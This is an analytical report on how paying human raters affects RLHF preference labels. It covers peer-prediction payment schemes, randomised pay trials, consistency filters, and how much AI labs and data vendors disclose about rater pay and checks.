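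Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) point out this flaw in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, and add that the payer must know the probabilities in advance. A developer with enough old labels on similar questions might estimate the probabilities from those. Differences in taste make this harder, because the developer has to model different types of rater. Miller and colleagues acknowledge this, and also suggest averaging a rater's scores against several other raters to reduce the role of luck.

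One repair is to have people also predict how others will answer. In *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, Prelec (2004) gives high scores to answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If 40% of raters choose answer B but the group expected only 30% to do so, B scores well even though most people chose A. People with minority opinions therefore have no reason to hide them. The drawback is that every rater has to make a prediction as well as a choice.

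Other repairs use several similar items. In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed paying raters for agreeing on the same item and penalising them for agreeing across different items. The bonuses and penalties cancel out for someone who gives the same answer to everything. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) extends this approach to questions with more than two possible answers, and ensures that honest reporting pays more than answering without looking. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) presents a scheme in which honesty pays best whatever the other raters do.

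These schemes assume that the items are interchangeable before anyone looks at them, but preference comparisons are linked. If A beats B and B beats C, A will probably beat C. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, make use of this link. One rater compares answers A and B to a prompt, another compares C with B, and a third compares C with A. Write $s_{AB}=1$ if the rater prefers A to B and −1 if not, and likewise for the other pairs. The rater who compared A with B receives

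$$s_{AB}\,s_{CB}-s_{AB}\,s_{CA}$$

A rater who finds A better than B has some evidence that A is strong and B is weak. C is then more likely to beat B than to beat A, so the expected bonus is larger than the expected penalty. For example, if the Bradley–Terry rewards are 1 for A, 0.5 for C and 0 for B, C beats B 62% of the time and beats A 38% of the time. Choosing A earns about 0.49 on average, and choosing B loses the same amount. If everyone always picks the first answer listed, the payment is zero.

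Chen and colleagues prove that raters earn at least as much by all answering honestly as by all using any other strategy, if people's preferences follow a broad family of models that includes Bradley–Terry. The only strategy that can pay equally well is for everyone to reverse their true choice, which is unlikely unless they conspire. The scheme may need up to six times as many comparisons as the developer had planned, because every pair needs a third answer to link it. The researchers tested it on data about people's preferences for sushi and music, but not on people rating chatbots. Honest reporting still had the advantage in those tests, even though the data did not fit their assumptions perfectly.

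The proof also assumes that a rater's only information about a pair is a private judgement of it, but real raters can all see which answer is longer. Chen and colleagues show that their payment in effect rewards verdicts that fit into a single ranking, and verdicts based on length always do. Honest raters sometimes contradict one another, so a pool of raters who always pick the longer answer would earn more than an honest pool, with less work.

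Raters who copy their choices from the same chatbot create the same difficulty. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the developer collect labels from chatbots too. The method then measures how closely raters' answers are related after accounting for those labels. If two raters agree only because both copied a chatbot, the method gives them no credit for agreeing. It detected low-effort cheating in real crowdsourcing datasets.

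A developer could try the same approach with length by sorting the pairs by which answer is longer and rewarding raters only for agreement that length doesn't explain. A rater who always picks the longer answer would then earn no more than one who always clicks on the left.

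## Testing whether pay has changed the ratings

Checks on individual raters can miss a bias that affects the whole pool. If a new pay scheme leads every rater to choose the longer answer slightly more often, nobody stands out, agreement between raters stays high, and repeated labels still match. To detect the change, a developer has to compare raters who differ only in pay, and the surest way to do that is to assign pay at random.

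### What randomised experiments have found

We found no experiment that randomly assigned pay schemes to people comparing language-model answers. One may exist, perhaps unpublished inside a lab, but the evidence we have on how pay affects preference labels is indirect.

Liu, Cai and colleagues' experiment on gold questions comes closest to testing whether pay changes ratings, because its participants were paid to compare real chatbot answers. But they could all earn the same basic pay and bonus, so the experiment can't show how the bonus affected the labels.

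Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, randomised pay, but for labelling images. They asked 307 people to judge whether each of 100 building entrances was accessible to wheelchair users. About half could earn £3 on top of the basic £4.50 if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were right. This group was 80.1% accurate, against 78.2% for the others, and spent 27% longer on each image. The gain in accuracy may have been small because the bonus rule rewarded improvement so little. Someone who improved from 78.2% to 80.1% would raise their chance of the bonus only from about 62% to 68%, which is worth 17 pence on average.

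The instructions affected accuracy more than the bonus did. Participants with precise rules, for example that a ramp must have a handrail, were 85.6% accurate, compared with 74.9% for those who knew only that wheelchair users must be able to enter without help. The bonus made a statistically significant difference only among participants with the precise rules, perhaps because extra effort achieves little when people don't know what counts as correct. A pay trial with vague instructions could therefore miss an effect that would appear with clearer instructions.

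*Motivating Crowdworkers with Nonmonetary Incentives and Payment Framing* (Adena, Janowska-Widomska and Harke, 2026) reports a much larger field experiment, with over 5,500 crowdworkers. The experiment varied automated praise and whether pay was framed as something to gain or something to lose. Praise raised job satisfaction, and the loss framing worked somewhat better than the gain framing, but overall neither praise nor framing had much effect on performance. If pay has similarly small effects on preference labels, only a large trial will detect them.

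### Designing a trial

To test whether paying raters per comparison instead of hourly makes them favour longer answers, a lab, or an outside auditor with access to a vendor's raters, should recruit the raters first and assign their pay afterwards. If raters could choose between offers, the groups would differ before anyone started. In their image experiment, Ho and colleagues had workers complete a recruitment task, then randomly assigned them to groups and showed each worker only their own group's offer. To learn whether pay also changes who signs up, the lab or auditor would have to advertise each scheme to a separate, randomly chosen group of people.

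Careful raters should earn about the same whether they are paid by the hour or by the pair. Otherwise the trial can't separate the effect of how raters are paid from the effect of how much they are paid. If a careful comparison takes four minutes, $15 an hour corresponds to $1 a pair. Both groups should have the same instructions, software and deadlines, and each batch of pairs should go to one rater in each group. If some raters earn too little, the auditor can top up their pay afterwards, without announcing it in advance, so that the top-up doesn't weaken the incentive being studied.

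Every batch should contain trap pairs, in which a shortcut leads to the wrong choice. An expert could pair a short, correct answer with a longer one containing an error that a careful reader would catch, or pair a frank answer with a flattering but worse one. Each trap pair needs a counterpart in which the longer or more flattering answer really is better. Comparing accuracy on the two kinds of pair shows whether careless raters are guessing or using the shortcut. The table assumes that careful raters get 95% of each kind right.

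| How raters judge the pairs | Correct on trap pairs | Correct on counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| Carefully every time | 95% | 95% |
| Carefully on 80%, guessing on the rest | 86% | 86% |
| Carefully on 80%, using the shortcut on the rest | 76% | 96% |

The auditor can then compare six outcomes:

| Outcome | What to compare between the groups |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct choices on trap pairs and their counterparts |
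| Taste for length or agreement | How often raters choose the longer or more agreeable answer in ordinary pairs |
| Score level | Average scores for the same single answers |
| Time | Minutes per pair, and how much they rise with the number of words |
| Drop-out | Who declines, skips items or quits, and when |
| Reward models | Which answers score highest with a model trained on each group's labels |

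The auditor should choose one main outcome before looking at the data. With six independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 26%.

Drop-out can undo the random assignment, because careful raters may be the first to leave the per-comparison group. The auditor can compare labels from the first day, before many raters have left, with labels from the whole trial. A gap between the groups that appears only later points towards drop-out or fatigue.

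Liu and colleagues warn that a finished chatbot's performance is a poor guide to how careful any one rater was, since developers mix labels from many raters and evaluate the result on dozens of measures. A trial avoids this mixing by training each reward model on labels from only one group. Because two models can differ by chance, the auditor could train 20 per group instead of one, each on a different random sample of that group's raters.

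These reward models also need a harder test than predicting choices in new pairs. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a system for simulating human feedback, tested reward models trained on simulated labels with up to 35% flipped. Each model picked the best of several answers to a prompt. Flipped labels were the most important cause of overoptimisation, in which answers keep scoring higher with the reward model but stop improving. The auditor should therefore have each group's model choose from 4, 16 and 64 answers, and check whether its choices get longer or more flattering as the number grows.

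### How many raters a trial needs

Suppose raters on hourly pay choose the longer answer in 50% of ordinary pairs, and the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 53% under pay per comparison. The number of independent labels needed in each group is about

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\times0.5\times0.5}{0.03^2}\approx4{,}360$$

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection. The number of labels needed falls with the square of the shift, so detecting a shift of 10 points would take only about 390 labels.

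Labels from one person aren't independent, however, since some people like long answers more than others do. A within-rater correlation, ρ, measures this. If ρ is 0.02, raters' personal rates of choosing the longer answer typically differ from the average by about 7 percentage points. With $m$ labels per rater, the auditor must multiply the number of labels by

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With 100 labels per rater and ρ at 0.02, this is 2.98, so each group needs about 13,000 labels from 130 raters. Recruiting more people is a better use of money than asking for more labels from each:

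| Labels per rater | Needed per group if ρ is 0.02 | Needed per group if ρ is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6,000 labels from 300 raters | 8,500 labels from 425 raters |
| 100 | 13,000 labels from 130 raters | 26,000 labels from 260 raters |
| 500 | 48,000 labels from 96 raters | 113,000 labels from 226 raters |

The auditor won't know ρ in advance but can estimate it from the vendor's old labels. The values here are only illustrations.

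If each of 260 raters also judges 20 trap pairs and 20 counterparts, the trial takes about 2,400 hours at four minutes a pair. Wages at $15 an hour come to about $36,000, excluding the vendor's fee and the cost of writing the trap pairs. With that many trap pairs and the same ρ, the auditor could detect a fall in accuracy from 85% to just under 82%.

Raters may behave differently after months of work than in the first few days, because they get bored or learn where they can get away with less effort. Keeping a smaller group on each pay scheme for longer would help, though with fewer raters only larger effects would be detectable.

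### What a developer can learn without a trial

A developer can compare the same raters under two pay schemes, much as researchers compared Amazon reviewers' paid and unpaid reviews. This removes the effect of lasting differences between people. But raters who switch from hourly pay to pay per comparison have also had more practice, may be more tired, and may bring old habits with them. Randomly assigning half of the raters to start with each scheme lets the developer separate the effect of pay from that of practice, but habits from the first scheme may still affect ratings under the second.

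Researchers can also compare ratings before and after a vendor changes how it pays. Suppose a vendor moves one project from hourly pay to pay per comparison, and the share of longer answers chosen rises from 52% to 57%. On a project that keeps hourly pay, it rises from 52% to 55%. The estimated effect of the change is 2 points, if the share would otherwise have risen equally on both projects. This assumption is risky because vendors rarely change pay for no reason. A vendor already worried about slow work may have tightened its quotas in the same week. Mixing the same old pairs into the work before and after the change at least ensures that different answers don't cause any shift on those pairs.

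The developer could also pay raters to judge pairs on which users have already voted. If users prefer the flattering answer 60% of the time and paid raters prefer it 50% of the time, pay is only one possible reason for the difference. The users who vote may be unusual, and the answer flattered them, not the raters. The developer could instead pay some users and subtract the old votes from the new total, but as with Airbnb's coupon, this works only if the people who would have voted anyway don't change their votes.

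### Raters without a settled preference

Labels can also be unstable because the rater had no real preference, and pay can't create one. Someone paid to compare two greetings may read both carefully and still not care which is better.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a 2026 position paper by Ghafouri and colleagues, applies a finding from opinion research to this problem. In 1964, Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions months apart often seemed to answer at random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. The paper distinguishes them from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever catches their attention, and from errors caused by a confusing task.

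A developer can test whether a label expresses a stable preference by repeating the item later, rewording it, changing the order of the answers, or comparing the rater's verdicts on different items that involve the same value. Repeating items mainly exposes non-attitudes, and rewording them exposes constructed preferences. None of these tests reliably catches a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developer meant "informative".

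The researchers applied some of these tests to two datasets. In PRISM, where people scored chatbots' answers on a 100-point scale, they found 44 cases in which a person's scores for the same answer to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as task errors and one as a real but unsettled view. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. That answer could seem either balanced or evasive to the same person at different times.

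We can't tell from these 44 cases how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent and classified them by judgement. Their estimates of inconsistency in PRISM also vary widely. In the main analysis, about 20% of similar pairs had scores at least 15 points apart, but in a check that used a wider pool of pairs, 55% did.

In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts made what the researchers considered the same request in different words, and 16.7% of the ratings on these pairs differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls 100 and a reworded version 0.

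PluriHarms also found that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. To measure consistency, the researchers compared how much each rater's scores varied across different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, with the variation in random sets of that rater's scores. They did not use repeated items. They then split the raters at the median and simulated panels of five. Panels from the more consistent half reversed the full pool's verdict on 17 prompts, compared with 11 for panels from the less consistent half. The more consistent half also rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful on average.

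The choice of raters matters, but the stricter verdicts aren't necessarily better. A rater who gives 20 to a question about preventing self-harm and 90 to a request for methods looks less consistent than one who gives both 90, but only because they see a difference between the two. Scores near 100 also have little room to vary, which may partly explain why consistent raters appeared stricter. Removing a random half of the raters would be a useful comparison, since some close verdicts would flip then too.

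### Filtering, weighting and correcting labels

Consistency filters can remove raters whose views are real but unsettled. A rater who prefers answer A three times out of four will often fail a repeat check, but a reward model could still learn from that weak preference.

Suppose 100 raters choose between blunt and gentle advice about a divorce. Thirty always choose the blunt answer and ten always choose the gentle one. The other 60 are torn and choose the gentle answer 60% of the time. The gentle answer gets 46% of all labels, but only 25% if the developer removes the torn raters. If the developer keeps them at half weight, the gentle answer gets 40%. Half weighting distorts the result less than removal does here, but it leaves more noise in the data when the inconsistent raters are in fact guessing.

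Filters based on agreement have a similar fault. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three common methods on two datasets in which earlier quality checks had identified spammers, people who answer without doing the task properly. One dataset contained 123 people's safety ratings of 350 items, and the other contained 207 MTurk workers' opinions about their work. The methods often removed genuine raters who disagreed with the majority. They did best when they removed fewer than 5% of raters, although spammers made up 15% of raters in one dataset and 19% in the other. When the methods removed more, the average labels moved away from those of the genuine raters. On the MTurk data, no method classified raters more accurately than treating everyone as genuine.

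Most spammers' labels looked much like other people's. The spammers who stood out were less random than genuine raters because they tended to give the same answer to everything, so filters that look for erratic raters will miss them. Repeat checks similarly miss a rater who always picks the longer answer. A developer that filters should therefore remove few people, and rely more on trap pairs and reading times than on unusual opinions.

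Researchers can use statistical models to try to separate dissent from carelessness instead of removing both. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes one designed to detect systematic disagreement between groups of raters. In tests, it recovered the correct labels for both a majority and a minority that had supplied a quarter as much data, and its estimates of raters' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values. But it overestimated disagreement when groups disagreed very little, and an item may have too few minority raters to tell dissent from spam.

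A simpler correction works backwards from the effort rate, η, but the developer must know what kind of error raters make. Suppose that a longer answer gets 52% of the labels and η is 0.8. If careless raters guess, the longer answer's share among careful raters is (0.52 − 0.10)/0.8, or 52.5%. If they always pick the longer answer, its share is (0.52 − 0.20)/0.8, or 40%, and the other answer should win. Trap pairs and their counterparts can show which assumption is closer to the truth. The developer doesn't need to know this to use filtering or weighting, but those methods can't recover the right winner if all the raters use the same shortcut.

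A pay trial would also allow a developer to correct labels for the pay scheme itself. It could fit one reward model to both groups' labels and add a term for length that applies only to raters paid per comparison:

$$\ln\frac{P(A\text{ preferred to }B)}{P(B\text{ preferred to }A)}=r_A-r_B+b\,w\,(L_A-L_B)$$

Here $L$ is an answer's length in hundreds of words, and $w$ is 1 for raters paid per comparison and 0 for raters paid by the hour. If $b$ is 0.12, an answer that is 100 words longer than an equally good one wins 53% of the time under pay per comparison and 50% under hourly pay. The developer drops the extra term when using the rewards to train a chatbot. This removes only the difference between the two pay schemes, so if raters on hourly pay also favour padding, that bias stays in the rewards.

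## What AI labs and data vendors disclose

A developer can correct its labels for the effects of pay only if it knows how its raters earned their money. Outsiders need the same information to judge a published win rate, but most large AI companies keep raters' pay, quotas and checks private. One company admits that it doesn't know how its suppliers treat their workers.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

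*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large AI models on 100 indicators, with one point for each kind of information a company disclosed. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored highest with 95, and xAI and Midjourney lowest with 14. The average fell partly because the researchers changed the indicators and made several of them harder to meet. Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report on themselves, down from 74% a year earlier.

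The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest. It covers models such as OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, which their makers have since replaced, so some companies may now disclose more or less than their scores suggest.

Three of the indicators concern data that people create for a model, including preference labels. The first requires a company to name its five largest sources of such data, such as an in-house team or a vendor. The second requires it to disclose the instructions it provides. The third, "data laborer practices", covers what the workers earn, the countries where at least a quarter of them live, and any protections they have. Stanford CRFM (2025), the research centre behind the index, publishes each company's answers and scores. The table covers the seven companies that submitted their own reports and Anthropic, for which the researchers prepared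 the first draft.

| Company | Sources | Instructions | Pay, location and protections | What the company disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 1 | 1 | 1 | In-house team in Israel, with a salary range |
| IBM | 1 | 1 | 1 | No new human-generated data |
| Writer | 0 | 1 | 1 | Instructions, but no knowledge of pay or conditions |
| Amazon | 0 | 0 | 0 | What it uses human data for |
| Anthropic | 0 | 0 | 0 | Wellbeing standards for vendors |
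| Google | 0 | 0 | 0 | General guidelines on hiring data workers |
| Meta | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

Three companies earned the point for pay and conditions, but only AI21 Labs published a pay figure. In Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report*, the company lists data team salaries of $60,000 to $150,000, depending on the role. That range is too wide to show what someone who compares answers earns. AI21 also mentions "incentive plans" but doesn't say what they reward, which is the detail that matters most for bias. The team compares each updated model with the old one and notes where it has got worse. AI21 doesn't say whether team members know which answers came from their employer's new model, which could bias their judgments.

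IBM earned all three points by stating, in Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, "We did not acquire net new human-generated data." The indicators cover only data that a company acquires specifically for the model being assessed. IBM also licenses data from Scale AI, and that data may contain paid labels that IBM doesn't have to describe. IBM generated other training data with other companies' models, including Mixtral and Phi-3.5. If raters' shortcuts shaped those models, they could indirectly affect IBM's model too. Other companies gained points the same way earlier. Wan and colleagues report that disclosure about human labour improved in 2024 partly because several companies clarified that they used none.

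Writer, which sells AI to businesses, uses human raters. According to Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*, the raters ranked answers against a rubric for helpfulness, factual accuracy and fit with what the user wanted, and received feedback on their early rounds. When asked about pay and conditions at its suppliers, Writer answered "we are not aware of their data labor practices", so it did not know whether raters earned more by rushing. Under the index's rules, that answer still earns the point.

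Writer also reports using 20 million pairs of "alignment data". At four minutes a pair, people would have needed about 1.3 million hours to judge them all. Outsiders can't tell whether Writer drew on a very large workforce or got much of this data from language models or existing datasets.

The other five companies scored zero. OpenAI and Meta answered "Not disclosed" to all three questions in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* and *Meta Transparency Report*. Amazon confirmed in CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* that it collects human preferences for RLHF and trains its raters with written guidelines, but it keeps the guidelines private.

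Anthropic uses internal teams and various vendors, and calls further details proprietary in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. Anthropic's standard contract requires crowd-work vendors to meet minimum wellbeing standards. The company also promises to work only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay, but it gives no pay figure, so outsiders can't check that promise.

In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google cites guidelines that it helped develop with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit. The guidelines call for running a pilot before each project and paying raters more than the local living wage. Google doesn't disclose what Gemini's raters earned. It told NPR in 2023 that its suppliers managed raters' pay, so it is also unclear who makes sure that raters get a living wage.

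Full marks on these indicators would still leave most questions about bias unanswered. The index's invented example of a good answer lists pay of $20 an hour for an in-house American team and 15,000 shillings a month for a vendor's workers in Kenya. A company could give that answer without disclosing its quotas, time limits, quality checks or rules on rejected work.

### What developers publish about their raters

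Early papers on RLHF disclosed more about raters than recent model documentation does. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT described a team of about 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, and explained how the company screened them. The raters who supplied its training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In the same year, Anthropic's researchers reported that they agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons. Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2 described over a million comparisons by raters who had passed a series of tests. It reported a reliability score between 0.37 and 0.55 for its human evaluations, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

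These figures show that people often disagree even after screening and training, which a reader of today's documents would have to guess. They don't show which company had the best raters, because each one used different questions and Meta used a different measure.

The old papers are also a poor guide to current practice. Anthropic published detailed instructions for raters in its earlier research, but Stanford CRFM gave the company no point for them because it was unclear whether it still used them.

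Recent system cards, the documents in which labs describe a new model and its safety tests, mention raters only briefly. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 lists "data provided by data-labeling services and paid contractors" among its training data. OpenAI's card for o3 refers to information that "human trainers" provide or generate. These descriptions show that paid people were involved, but not how many.

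Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access to the unfiltered models and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That averages about 2,700 exchanges per person. The figures are a rare indication of how many people help train one lab's models, but they don't show how many exchanges involved a comparison or what anyone earned.

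Papers on public datasets, such as NVIDIA's on its HelpSteer data, give more detail about vendors, raters and the handling of labels than papers on private datasets. Anyone can download the public labels and test whether raters favoured longer answers. NVIDIA wants other developers to trust and use its data, which gives it a reason to be open that labs with private preference data don't have.

### What vendors advertise and what workers report

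Vendors publicise their pay mainly to attract workers. DataAnnotation, a platform connected with the vendor Surge AI, has advertised work from $20 an hour. In October 2025, TechCrunch reported figures from Mercor, a vendor that recruits professionals such as doctors and lawyers. Mercor said it paid its more than 30,000 contractors over $85 an hour on average, and more than $1.5 million a day in total. If the true figures were close to these, the daily total would pay for about 17,600 hours of work, or 35 minutes per contractor. Many contractors were presumably idle on any given day, so the hourly rate is a poor guide to their income.

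Raters can also earn less per hour worked than the advertised rate. If a rater gets $20 for each approved hour but spends two hours of an eight-hour day on unpaid tests, instructions and expired tasks, they earn $15 an hour.

Journalists and courts have revealed details that companies did not publish. *TIME* reported in January 2023 that OpenAI's contracts with the vendor Sama set a rate of $12.50 an hour for labelling violent and sexual text, while Sama's workers in Kenya took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. Sama replied that the $12.50 also covered costs such as buildings and managers, and that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax. These figures don't show what raters earn now, because the workers labelled text for a safety filter rather than comparing answers, and the contracts ended in 2022. But they do show that a lab could mislead readers about workers' pay by publishing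 only what it pays the vendor.

Later that year, the *Washington Post* interviewed workers in the Philippines who used Remotasks, a platform owned by Scale AI. Many said the platform had delayed, reduced or cancelled their payments. Scale replied that such problems were extremely rare and that it kept improving the payment system. Workers in California sued Scale in December 2024 and January 2025, alleging that it had wrongly treated them as independent contractors and underpaid them. Scale said it complied with the law. A complaint gives only one side's account, but a lawsuit can force a company to produce contracts and time records that it might not otherwise publish.

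A vendor could show what its workers typically earn by publishing the median pay per hour worked, including unpaid time, for each country and type of project. Accounts from aggrieved workers and the vendor's own advertisements can't show this.

The ownership of data vendors matters as well as rater pay. Wan and colleagues name Turing and Mercor as newer vendors and mention Meta's deal for Scale AI, in which Meta bought 49% of the company in 2025. A vendor that one lab partly owns may collect ratings of both that lab's models and its rivals'. Anyone reading a comparison between Meta's model and a competitor's should know if Scale supplied the raters, though that wouldn't prove that any label is biased.

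### Laws on paid reviews and training data

Governments regulate paid reviews more closely than paid preference labels. Since October 2024, a US Federal Trade Commission rule has banned businesses from offering rewards for consumer reviews on the condition, stated or implied, that they express a particular sentiment. A seller may offer $5 for any review of a kettle, whatever its rating, but may not require five stars. The reviewer should still disclose the payment.

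Since April 2025, the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has banned fake reviews and reviews that hide a reward. Businesses that publish reviews must also take reasonable steps to keep these off their sites. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

The American rule covers what a reward depends on, while the British rule bans hiding rewards from readers. The evidence from Amazon suggests that disclosure alone isn't enough. But the American rule has a gap too. If a seller kept choosing generous reviewers, an investigator would struggle to prove that the seller had made the reward conditional on a good review.

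Neither law fits raters well. The American rule covers reviews displayed on websites or platforms, which excludes labels in a private dataset. A lab that paid its raters extra for preferring its own model would probably not break the rule, but it could break more general laws against misleading claims if it then advertised the result as a fair test.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, using a template from the European Commission. The template has sections on public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data. Google discloses in its summary for Gemma 4 that it trains models on data from its users, such as their chats with Gemini Apps. A developer can complete the template without revealing what its raters earn or how it checks them.

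The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, scores these summaries. In its *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the lab gives Anthropic's section on private data sources 35% for transparency. In *Muse Spark*, it gives Meta's summary as a whole 54%. These scores measure how well a company filled in the template, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether raters had time to read the answers.

The EU's voluntary code of practice goes slightly further. Companies that sign it agree to document how they annotated their data and what resources they used. The EU's AI Office can ask to see this record, but companies do not have to publish it. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher on the index than other companies, but mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. Their higher scores are therefore little evidence that the code has made companies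 more open about raters.

### Reasons for secrecy and for openness

Google's main argument for secrecy, as it told Stanford CRFM, is that detailed information about training data could help attackers reconstruct or manipulate that data. This concern is reasonable for vendors' names, because someone who wanted to corrupt a model could apply to become a rater. It is much less convincing for pay, because an attacker gains almost nothing from learning that raters earn $18 an hour and have no daily quota.

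Anthropic instead cites competition. Detailed instructions for raters can reflect years of work on what makes a good answer, and a rival could copy them. Pay rates are harder to defend as a trade secret, since vendors show them to every recruit and a rival could learn them by signing up. Labs may also fear that publishing rates would lead raters to demand more, which would raise the labs' costs but gives the public little reason to prefer secrecy.

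Vendors need to keep some details of their quality checks secret, because gold questions are useless once raters know them. But they can safely publish what share of the work consists of gold questions, the pass mark and how many raters failed. Publishing pay figures for a small group, such as three cardiologists in Norway, could reveal what one of them earns. Reporting pay in bands and setting a minimum group size would largely solve this privacy problem.

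The main argument for disclosure is that bad labels can harm people who have no way to investigate them. If a model turns out to flatter people, its developer can examine the data, but its users can't, and neither can a hospital choosing between two models based on published win rates. Disclosure would also help raters compare employers. It would benefit the developer too, which would have to find out how its vendor pays people before disclosing it.

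A company could still fill in a disclosure form inaccurately, so an independent auditor should check it against payroll and task records. According to Stanford CRFM's report on IBM, an outside firm, Schellman, has access to IBM's training data for an audit. A lab could give an auditor similar access to its vendor's records and publish only the completed form.

### A disclosure form for paid ratings

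A developer should complete one form for each preference dataset or published evaluation, and start a new one whenever the pay, quota or vendor changes. Otherwise an average could hide a month in which raters had to work twice as fast. The vendor's contract should require it to supply the figures, so that the developer can't answer "don't know". All the entries in the last column are invented.

| Item | What to state | Example |
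|---|---|---|
| Payer | Who funds the ratings, who employs the raters, who decides which raters stay, and any stake these parties have in the models | The lab pays a vendor $32 an hour. The vendor employs the raters. A lab team separate from the model's builders decides who stays. The lab made one of the two models. |
| Pay basis and rate | Hourly, per item or salary; what raters receive, by country; bonuses; unpaid time | $18 an hour in the US and $9 in the Philippines, plus $2 an hour for passing checks. Training and expired tasks are paid. |
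| Quota | Any target or cap, and what happens to raters who miss the target | Target of 12 pairs an hour, with no penalty. Maximum of six hours a day. |
| Time per item | Median time for short and long items, and any time limit | 3 minutes for pairs under 600 words and 13 minutes for pairs over 2,000. Limit of 45 minutes. |
| Checks | Type, share of the work and results | Gold questions are 4% of items, and the shorter answer is right in half of them. Raters got 92% right. Repeats are 3% of items, and 87% of the labels matched. |
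| Rejection rule | When the developer discards labels or removes raters, whether they still get paid, and how they can appeal | Labels go if a rater fails 6 of 20 gold questions. Raters keep their pay and can appeal within 14 days. This removed 2% of labels. |
| Agreement | How often two raters chose the same answer, before and after filtering, and how ties count | 69% before filtering and 70% after, excluding pairs that either rater called a tie. |
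| Drop-out | How many people the vendor invited, started and lost, and the share of items skipped | 400 invited, 300 started and 246 finished. Raters skipped 6% of items, mostly for lack of expertise. |
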